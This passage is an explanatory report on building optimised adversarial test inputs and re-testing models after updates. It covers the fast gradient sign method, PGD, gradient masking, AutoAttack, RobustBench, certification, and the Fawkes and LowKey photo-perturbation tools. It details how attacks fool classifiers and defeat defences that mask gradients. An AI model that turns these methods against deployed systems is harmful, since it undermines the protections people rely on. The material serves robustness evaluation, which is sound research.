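# Optimised adversarial test instances for foundation models, and what they show after the models are updated

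## How a test instance is built by optimisation and what its result means

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) traces the term to a 2013 paper led by Christian Szegedy, which showed that changes too faint for a person to see could make an image classifier misidentify the object in a photograph. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the most famous case, in which a classifier labelled a panda as a gibbon after researchers added a weak speckled pattern to the picture.

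Most work on optimised adversarial inputs treats them as a security problem, but they can also serve as hard tests. Someone evaluating a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude) can write difficult questions and hope the model gets some wrong, or search for inputs that it gets wrong.

A *test instance* is one input together with the answer or behaviour that counts as correct. The *source model* is the model used to optimise or select the instance, and the *target model* is the model under evaluation. They are usually the same model at the time of the search, but they differ after the next *update*, which can be anything from an unannounced patch to a new release. If the updated model gets the old instances right, its developer may have made it more robust, or the instances may have been specific to the old model. An evaluator can't tell which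 from the score alone.

### Why evaluators go looking for failures

Ordinary benchmarks can lose the ability to distinguish the leading models reliably, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls saturation. The paper examines 60 widely used text benchmarks for it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that nearly half of them show signs of saturation, and adds that new tasks take so much time and money to write and check that benchmark builders struggle to keep up with the models. Random testing also misses rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell over about once in 110,000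 episodes. Random testing would have needed more episodes than the training had used to have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. Their search found one with about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. For language models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is concerned with harmful outputs whose probability lies between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁷ per response, a billion responses would contain about a hundred harmful outputs.

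### Model, alterations, objective, search

Building a test instance requires a model, a set of alterations that the evaluator permits, an objective that measures failure, and a procedure that searches those alterations for one that scores well on the objective.

An altered image is a valid test only if the alterations leave the correct answer unchanged. If somebody alters a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8, a classifier that answers "8" has made no mistake. Researchers on image classifiers therefore start from a picture whose label they know and permit only small changes, typically by limiting the change in each pixel's value to some amount ε. The changes are kept small so that the known label still applies. Goodfellow calls it a misconception that they must be small to hide the alteration from people. Evaluators would like to test a classifier on every possible image, but nobody has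 labelled them all and human labelling is slow, so they reuse the label of a nearby picture and make ε as large as they can without changing the right answer.

Text has no comparable ε, because adding a single word such as "not" can reverse the answer. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) deals with this by checking validity directly. It starts from programming problems, such as colouring the points of a network with two or three colours, that come with a reference solver and graded tests. A system of several AI agents then rewrites each problem to remove the cues that would let a model recall the textbook solution. A rewrite is kept only if it passes a "validity gate", which requires it to have the same answer and class of computational difficulty as the original and to be well posed and solvable. Among the valid rewrites, the search looks for the one that causes the most failures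 across a fixed panel of code-writing models, rather than in a single model. It counts only models that solved the original problem.

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that adversarial problems have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate with language models. The criticism seems fair for permitted alterations, because an evaluator must know which rewrites preserve the answer to interpret a failure on one of them.

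An evaluator usually cares only whether the model's answer is wrong. Most small changes to the input don't alter that result, so they don't show a search what to try next. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual remedy, which is to optimise a smooth substitute. One common choice is the margin, the model's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer minus its score for the right one. The margin rises as the model gets closer to an error and becomes positive when the model makes one.

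The evaluator sets a *search budget*, which is the queries, computation, time and model access that the search can use. Of these, model access most affects how the search works.

### Searching with the weights, and without them

An evaluator who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which gives, for every number in the input, how fast the objective changes when that number changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest way of using it. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every coordinate by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss J (the measure of error that training tries to reduce):

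$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where x is the input, y the correct answer and θ the weights.

For example, a linear model with two inputs and weights (2, −1) computes twice the first coordinate minus the second and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. The input (1, 1) scores 1, and "positive" is the correct answer. The gradient of the score with respect to the input equals the weights, so decreasing the first coordinate and increasing the second lowers the score. Changing each by ε = 0.4 gives (0.6, 1.4), which scores 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. The model answers "negative" for this input, so the evaluator can use (0.6, 1.4) with the correct answer "positive" as a test instance.

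For a linear model, no other permitted change lowers the score more. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. With n inputs whose weights have average size m, the fall is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs while each change stays small. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers, which take in many pixels, are fragile. The error rate of their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after one step with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Deep networks aren't linear, so the step only approximates the most damaging change, but it still made a deeper network for recognising digits get 89.4% of the altered images wrong. Carlini and colleagues warn that the method was not designed as a strong test and that evaluators should not rely on it alone. Stronger searches repeat smaller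 steps many times.

Many evaluators can query a model but have no access to its weights. They can still estimate the gradient from the model's scores. In the linear example, the starting point scores 1, (1.1, 1) scores 1.2 and (1, 1.1) scores 0.9, and these differences give the weights 2 and −1 exactly. Real inputs have far too many coordinates to query each one separately. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, instead nudge all the coordinates at once in random directions, compare the scores on either side, and average over many nudges. Some models return only a label with no score, so the search has to follow the boundary between two answers, which is even slower. Carlini and colleagues estimate that, on standard image collections, gradient searches generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while searches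 by query can easily need over 100,000 queries. The literature calls a search with full access to the model "white-box" and one without it "black-box". A word cannot be moved by 0.4, so searches on text swap words or have another model rewrite the passage.

### Worst-case error, and why a search only bounds it

Write S(x) for the set of permitted alterations of x, including x itself. The *worst-case error* of a model f is

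$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x')\ \text{is wrong}\big)\Big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over inputs. So R(f) is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted alteration makes the model fail. Nobody can compute that maximum directly for a large model, because S(x) has too many members to try. A search tries some of them and returns one, A(x). What the evaluator measures is therefore

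$$\hat{R}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(A(x))\ \text{is wrong}\big)\big] \le R(f)$$

The inequality holds for each input, whatever search is used, provided the search stays inside S(x). If the search finds a failure, both sides equal 1. If it finds none, the left side equals 0, while the right side may be 0 or 1 because the search may have missed a failure. On a finite sample of inputs, the usual sampling error is added. An unsuccessful search therefore does not prove robustness, and the "accuracy under attack" that papers report is an upper limit on the accuracy that would survive the best possible attack. Setting an upper limit on the worst-case error requires a mathematical proof covering all of S(x), which researchers call a certificate.

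Uesato and colleagues call the difference between R and R̂ the model's "obscurity" to the search being used. It can be large for mundane reasons, such as an unlucky starting point. Gowal and colleagues give a toy case with one input and three classes, where failures lie towards one end of the permitted range. A standard gradient search climbs uphill from a random starting point and reaches the wrong end half the time. Even with two random starts, it misses the existing failures in 25% of runs.

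Some checks can show whether a search was at least competent. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether more failures appear, and confirming that the model's accuracy falls to chance when the permitted changes become very large. They also recommend running a search that ignores gradients. If it beats the one that uses them, something in the model is hiding useful gradients. In the work on weak attacks, one network trained on adversarial examples passed that last check. Its accuracy was 47% under a gradient search and 51% under a query-based search, and the query-based search succeeded where the gradient search had failed on only 0.2% of images. The paper calls this "far from conclusive", which seems fair because a third search might still find more failures.

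Worst-case error differs from *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the failure under a stated scoring rule. If an evaluator makes ten attempts on each of a hundred inputs and exactly one attempt succeeds on each input, the attack success rate is 10%, even though 100% of the inputs have a demonstrated failure.

Neither number is the rate at which ordinary users will meet the failure, because the search deliberately targets inputs that are likely to cause it. To estimate that rate, the evaluator has to weight each failure by how much rarer such inputs are in ordinary use than in the search. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues estimated the humanoid's fall rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, against 510,000 for random testing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a different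 method to estimate rates for language models. They sample only from the model itself, but keep shifting effort towards half-finished responses that look likely to end badly.

### The same test after an update

A *frozen test set* is a collection of instances that the evaluator reuses unchanged on later models. In a *re-optimised test*, known in the literature as adaptive testing, the evaluator runs a new search against the model being evaluated. *Transfer* occurs when an instance found on a source model also makes a different target model fail.

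Running a frozen set on an updated model still gives a valid lower bound on the new model's worst-case error. The permitted alterations depend on the input, not the model, so an old instance is still a member of S(x), and any error the new model makes on it counts as a failure. But the evaluator no longer has any reason to think the bound is close, because the search maximised the failures of a different model.

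The linear model shows how far off it can be. The table gives the source model and three possible updates. In each row, a new gradient-sign step of 0.4 from (1, 1) produces the re-optimised instance. For a linear model, this instance is the worst permitted input.

| Weights | Score on (1, 1) | Score on the frozen instance (0.6, 1.4) | Re-optimised instance | Score on the re-optimised instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
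| (2, −1), source model | 1 | −0.2 | (0.6, 1.4) | −0.2 |
| (2, −0.9) | 1.1 | −0.06 | (0.6, 1.4) | −0.06 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 2.2 | (1.4, 0.6) | −0.2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.9 |

An update to (2, −0.9) barely changes the model, which still fails on the old instance. An update to (−1, 2) passes the old instance with a score of 2.2, but fails on (1.4, 0.6) by the same margin by which the source model failed on (0.6, 1.4), so it is no more robust. Its worst-case error on this one input is 1, while the frozen test gives a lower bound of 0, which is correct but gives no information about that error. The model with weights (1, 0.5) is robust here because its lowest permitted score is 0.9. Someone who ran only the frozen instance would see both models pass, with scores of 2.2 and 1.3, and would if anything prefer the one that is not robust.

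Something similar happens with real networks. In Uesato and colleagues' study, the "update" was a defence, a second network that cleaned up each image before an existing classifier processed it. Its designers had won a competition with it against more than 100 attacks made without access to the system. The defended system was 75% accurate on images optimised against the classifier alone, but 0% accurate on images optimised by gradient search through the whole system. The transferred images therefore gave a lower bound of 25% on an error rate that was 100%. How well such instances transfer depends on how similar the two models are, which an evaluator generally doesn't know when a commercial model is updated without explanation.

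A fresh search does not always give the better bound. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained their digit network on adversarial examples and then tested it on both fresh and old ones. Fresh examples, made on the retrained network with the single gradient step, produced 17.9% errors, while examples made on the original network produced 19.6%. The old instances were slightly harder, so the fresh search must have missed some failures. How well a re-optimised test finds failures is limited by its search budget. It is therefore sensible to run both tests and count an input as failed if either breaks it, which follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues to report the worst result for each example across all attacks.

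Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may fail an instance today and pass it tomorrow without any update. If a model fails 5% of the time on each of 1,000 candidate inputs, a search that tries each input once and keeps the failures will keep about 50. When the evaluator reruns those 50 on the same model, about 47 or 48 will pass. If the evaluator reruns them only on the updated model, and not on the source model, a similar pass rate will look like progress even if the update changed nothing.

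Goodfellow distinguishes the two kinds of test by who moves first. A defender who moves second can train on the attacks and usually wins, but one who commits before the attacker adapts is in an extremely difficult position. An evaluator who uses a frozen test set has moved first and is at a disadvantage, especially if the developer has seen the instances. Carlini and colleagues call tests that do not adapt to the defence "of very limited utility". That is true for showing that a defence works, but a frozen set is a sound and easy way to show that an old failure is still there.

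Stored failures can also guide a search for new ones. Uesato and colleagues tried replaying the starting positions from which their agents had failed during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, which was much better than random testing. But for one of the five humanoid agents, none of the stored positions produced a fall, although the agent could still fall. On a simulated driving task, fewer than 20 of the stored cases were usable and none caused a crash, while random testing found crashes at a median of about one in 1,000 episodes. Their main method instead trained a small network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict which starting positions would lead to failure. It then ran a new search, testing the final agent from the positions that looked worst. This found a failure in a median of 33 episodes on the humanoid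 and 5 on the driving task. The method works only as long as successive versions fail in related ways.

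## AutoAttack: rerunning one attack procedure on every new image classifier

Nine papers accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, proposed defences for image classifiers and claimed, without mathematical proof, that they held even against an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked all nine within the limits each paper had set on altering images. Seven of the defences worked by misleading the attacker's search for alterations that cause errors. Without the extra training that some of the papers recommended, accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last.

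The original tests were no more careless than usual. By then, researchers routinely tested defences with searches that take many small gradient steps, and these defences had appeared to withstand them.

### Projected gradient descent and gradient masking

The usual search of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats a small version of the gradient-sign step and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted range:

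$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here L is the objective, η is the step size, and P_S replaces any point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. If each pixel may change by at most ε, P_S clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For the linear model with weights (2, −1), starting at (1, 1) with ε = 0.4 and η = 0.25, one step gives (0.75, 1.25). The next would give (0.5, 1.5), which P_S clips to (0.6, 1.4), the same failure that a single step of size ε produced earlier.

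Now suppose the developer makes the model round each coordinate to the nearest tenth before applying the weights. A tiny change to the input no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD never leaves (1, 1), and the evaluator records no failure. But rounding doesn't change (0.6, 1.4), and the model still scores it at −0.2. Researchers call this *gradient masking* because the model still has the failure but no longer has a gradient that helps the search find it.

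Athalye and colleagues got past non-differentiable steps like this one by running the model normally to compute its answer but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. In the example, this recovers the weights (2, −1), and the search works again. The approximation is slightly wrong on real defences, so the search often needs more steps. Some defences altered the image at random before classifying it, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences first ran a long computation on the image, which made gradients shrink to nothing or grow enormously. For those, they searched only among images that the computation would leave unchanged.

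The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify adversarial examples generated during training. Madry and colleagues' defence generates these examples with PGD. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of gradient masking, such as an attack succeeding more often with one large step than with many small ones. They warned that the signs might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers still came to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences that mask gradients do not show the signs.

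Developers responded by designing attacks against their own defences. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that many of these newer defences still fell to attacks designed by others. A developer has to show that no attack works, and a critic can refute that with a single successful one, yet the developer usually has less reason to keep looking.

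### The four searches in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed hand-tuning for much of the unreliability in robustness evaluations. Someone had to choose a step size and an objective for each defence, so even researchers who tried to follow the published advice on evaluation could get it wrong. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack instead runs four attacks with fixed settings. An input counts as a failure if any of the four makes the classifier mislabel it.

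Two of the searches are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, which Croce and Hein call Auto-PGD. Each search begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so that it explores widely. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if it left the step size unchanged at the last check and has not improved on its best value since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six hand-set versions of PGD on 43 models, using the common cross-entropy objective. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which very large steps worked best.

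The two versions of Auto-PGD differ in their objective. One uses cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. If z_j is the model's score for class j and y is the correct class,

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1. A developer can cause this without changing any of the model's answers, by multiplying all its scores by a large number. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, that class has a probability of about 0.67 and the gradient is useful. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 keeps their ranking, but the computer then rounds the probabilities to exactly 1, 0 and 0, which makes the gradient exactly zero.

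The other version uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" are the raw scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the correct class and its closest rival. The denominator is the gap between the highest and the third-highest score. Multiplying every score by the same number multiplies both gaps equally, so the ratio does not change. It is −0.5 for the scores 2, 1, 0 and also for 2,000, 1,000, 0. The plain margin described earlier grows and shrinks with the scores. On individual models, attacks using the plain margin left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR to push the image towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

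FAB, the minimum-distance attack, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer, and the evaluator then checks whether that alteration is within ε. FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as a flat surface and moves the image towards it. It also uses gradients, but of the raw scores instead of a loss, and Croce and Hein describe it as effective on some models that mask gradients.

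The last component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, checks the model's output scores, and stops after 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, but it does not depend on the information that gradient masking removes.

### What happened to the published figures

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one of the 49 models without random components, measured accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the developers' own figure, which they had obtained with a search that used 180 restarts and far more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging the gradients over 20 draws.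 Measured accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models, each named after the first author of the paper that proposed it. The figures are the percentages of test images that each model classifies correctly when each pixel may change by up to about 8/255 of its range.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
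|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Pang's model has no robustness, but the cross-entropy search alone would have made it look by far the most robust of the four models. The scaling problem affects Atzmon's model, whose scores are so large that almost every entry in the cross-entropy gradient is zero. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective. On Xiao's model, FAB found nothing, and random queries did better than any of the gradient searches. The DLR search is the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best one on any model, while the cross-entropy search was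 89 points behind on one model.

Square Attack can also be much weaker than Auto-PGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes a face classifier with a defence meant to keep its training data private. The classifier kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack but 0.9% under either version of Auto-PGD, and every image was misclassified under at least one of the four attacks. An evaluator without access to the weights could have run only Square Attack, and would have called the model robust.

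A single attack that looks strong can also overstate a classifier's robustness when nobody is trying to hide a weakness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for one training method under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In the same experiments, a network trained on single-step adversarial examples learned to resist the search used in training, but it classified none of the images altered by AutoAttack correctly, compared with 84.89% of ordinary images.

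### RobustBench keeps the procedure and changes the images

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, around AutoAttack. When a developer submits a model, the maintainers run AutoAttack's four searches on it themselves, so the adversarial images are optimised against that model's own weights. The leaderboard stores no adversarial images. The maintainers keep the starting photographs, the size of the permitted changes and the search the same for every model. For example, each pixel value may change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and by up to 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. In this report's terms, RobustBench is a re-optimised test with a standard search budget.

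The maintainers tested adversarial examples from one model on other models, and the results give a reason not to store the images. The examples transferred well between robust models, between ordinary models, and from ordinary models to robust ones, but poorly from robust models to ordinary ones. A successor that had lost its robustness altogether could therefore score well on a frozen set optimised on a robust classifier.

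A fixed attack procedure doesn't work on every model, so RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence: models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. Testing these properly requires an attack written for each defence, and Croce and colleagues know of no standard method that works across them. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if such a method appears. The exclusions seem like the right trade-off for a ranking, since a wrongly high score would do more harm than a missing one. But readers can't infer how robust a model is from its absence from the leaderboard.

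Even for an admissible model, AutoAttack can report too high an accuracy. Xiao's model, at 18.50% in the table, dropped to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. They then added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient searches achieved. They run further attacks on flagged models and invite outsiders to do the same, and the leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack figure and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For models without this problem, the two figures can be almost the same. The top CIFAR-10 entry in the paper had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% with an additional search.

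This column also matters because developers know exactly what AutoAttack does and can overfit defences to its fixed procedure, much as they can to a fixed set of images, though with more effort. The maintainers ask for outside attacks partly to catch such defences.

Writing an attack for each unusual defence takes expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models could do it. The results were erratic, and the measured robustness of a defence could depend almost entirely on who wrote the attack. One defence's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 0.7% under an attack by Claude 3.5 Sonnet paired with OpenAI's o3, but only to 83.8% under one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode. Another defence stayed at 78.2% under all three attacks listed for it. These were models of early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models could do.

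RobustBench was still in general use in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as its current standard tool. *VanillaBench* criticises the leaderboard for listing no ordinary models for comparison, which hides how much accuracy the robust models lose on unaltered images. It finds that this loss has shrunk in recent models but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

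*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used a milder combination of single-step and PGD attacks as its main test instead of AutoAttack, which pushed nearly every ordinary classifier below 10% accuracy and left little to compare. The paper also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Two of the paper's training set-ups appeared to improve robustness under the milder test but showed no change under AutoAttack. If the aim is to estimate worst-case error, that counts against the milder test, because a model may only have become harder for a weak search to break.

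Models may also rank differently against an attacker with less access than AutoAttack has. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the most robust model under AutoAttack, with an attack success rate of 25.48%, did worse than its closest competitors against attacks made without its weights. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and such attacks are often built on ordinary networks. The worst-case figure is still correct for this model, but a developer cannot rely on it to choose which model to deploy if attackers can only send queries.

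### AutoAttack on CLIP

CLIP is a vision foundation model that matches images to written descriptions, so it can sort photographs into categories it was never specifically trained on. Like any undefended classifier, it is easily fooled by small changes to an image. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), changing each pixel by no more than 1/255 can be enough to make it err. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), AutoAttack reduced CLIP's average accuracy over 15 image collections to 2.69%. The best robust version tested averaged 43.85% under attack, but its accuracy varied widely, with 86.67% on a collection of common objects and 9.02% on a collection of aircraft types.

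The same four searches can run on CLIP, but the results often aren't comparable from paper to paper. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), "AutoAttack" means only the two versions of Auto-PGD, without FAB or Square Attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) likewise uses two objectives, and reports that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers are significantly stronger than those computed with 16-bit numbers. An evaluator who switches to 16 bits to save memory can therefore make an unchanged model look more robust.

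The evaluator also has to decide whether to give the search access to the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) protects CLIP by processing each incoming image. Its main comparison, which uses ten steps of PGD, assumes that attackers know CLIP's weights but do not know about the added processing. The source model is therefore unprotected CLIP and the target model is protected CLIP, so the comparison measures how well failures transfer. The image-cleaning defence described earlier collapsed once the search ran through the whole system, which is a reason to read such results cautiously.

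### Certificates

A certificate sets an upper limit on worst-case error. To produce one, a verifier replaces the single input with the whole permitted range and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on every number in the network. For the linear model with weights (1, 0.5), both coordinates lie between 0.6 and 1.4, so the score lies between 0.9 and 2.1. Because the score can't be negative, the model is provably right on every permitted input.

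In a deep network the verifier has to overestimate the range at most layers, and the overestimates accumulate. It never certifies an input wrongly, but it often fails to certify inputs that are safe. RobustBench leaves certificates out because they tend to understate robustness badly unless the developer trained the model with certification in mind. For models trained that way, the certified accuracy can be close to the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein tested one classifier of handwritten digits that came with a proof of at least 93.32% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its worst-case error on those test images lies between 6.04% and 6.68%.

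Layer-by-layer proofs have not scaled to large image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a statistical route. They classify many copies of an image, each with different random noise of standard deviation σ added, and return the answer that wins most often. If the winning class has a probability of at least p on noisy copies, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

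$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, R is about 1.28. Since p is an estimate from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and it covers the smoothed classifier only, not the network inside it.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet within a distance of 0.5. RobustBench allows every value in an image to change by up to 4/255, which in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can produce a distance of about 6.1. The certificate therefore does not rule out failures among the alterations that RobustBench permits.

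### Carrying a certificate over to changed weights

The probability p depends on how one particular network classified the noisy copies. Changing the weights may change some of those classifications, and the theorem doesn't limit how many. Strictly, then, every update invalidates every certificate, and certifying again is slow. Certifying 500 images for one ImageNet classifier took 27.82 hours.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, found a way to keep part of the work. They run the updated network on the same noisy copies as before and count how often it disagrees with the old one. If the two disagree with probability at most ζ, the old winner can have lost at most ζ of its share, so the updated smoothed classifier has a certified distance of

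$$R' = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)$$

as long as p − ζ is above one half. In the example above, a ζ of 0.01 reduces the distance from 1.28 to about 1.23. The saving comes from statistics: a probability close to zero takes far fewer samples to pin down than one near the middle. For the same precision, their calculation gives 41,500 samples when the true value is 0.05 and 216,900 when it is 0.5.

The method therefore tolerates only a small amount of disagreement, however many weights have changed. Storing the weights as 8-bit whole numbers produced an average ζ of 0.006 on ImageNet and 0.009 on CIFAR-10. Deleting the smallest 10% of the weights produced 0.008 and 0.010. The speedup was largest on CIFAR-10, where re-certifying an 8-bit network took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. On ImageNet, the time fell from 27.82 hours to 22.45. When 20% of the weights were deleted, reuse gave no real speedup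 on ImageNet and was slower than starting again at two of the three noise levels tested. If an update changed the answer on a tenth of the noisy copies, every image whose old p was 0.6 or less would lose its certificate entirely.

Layer-by-layer proofs can also be reused after an update. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) gives the example of a toy network with one input between 0 and 0.1 and another between 0.3 and 0.4. A neuron computes five times their sum, so its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If an update raises the first weight from 5 to 6, the upper limit becomes 2.6 and the old proof no longer covers it. The paper's tool, FANC, therefore keeps widening the range in advance while the rest of the network still gives the right answer, and stores the result as a template. After an update, it adjusts the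 template to the new weights and checks that it still leads to the right answer. If it does, and the new range fits inside it, the verifier can stop at that layer.

On small classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, FANC made verification up to 4.1 times faster, though the median gain was 1.55 times for networks with reduced precision and 1.48 times for networks with deleted weights. It works only when each layer's outputs stay within a bounded distance of the original network's. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that records how the verifier divided a hard problem into easier cases and tries the same division on an updated network with the same architecture. If the weights change by less than a fixed bound, the old division is still the right one.

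None of this comes close to a new release of a foundation model. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied the reuse of templates between different questions about a single network, which is easier than reuse after an update. Its limit study used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons each. Even there, templates sometimes slowed verification. A template has to allow for every neuron that might switch on or off in any of the cases it covers, and when those neurons differ a lot between cases, it becomes too loose to prove anything. The paper's improved method, which skips templates where they are unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

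A developer who controls the update can retrain the network in a way that preserves the properties already proved. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) does this by using the existing certificates to guide retraining on a new task. An outside evaluator doesn't control the update and may not even see the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that show, without revealing either model's weights, that a retrained model differs from a trusted one only within an agreed limit, for instance on the overall size of the change. The evaluator would still need a certificate that remains valid for changes within that limit.

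## Perturbed photographs tested on later vision models

Fawkes, a free program that academic researchers released in July 2020, makes faint adversarial alterations to a person's photographs before they go online, so that face-recognition systems built from those photographs will fail to recognise the person. LowKey, released in January 2021, does the same through a website. Once a company has copied an altered photograph from the web, the person can no longer change that copy, so the same alteration has to work against every model the company adopts afterwards.

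*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested both tools on older and newer face-recognition models. The study was about privacy, but an evaluator can treat the altered photographs as a fixed test set.

### How an altered photograph causes a wrong match

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from, so that it later makes mistakes on untouched inputs. Here the altered photographs go into the system's stored collection, and the system has to identify an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera, whereas in the tests described so far the model had to classify the altered image itself.

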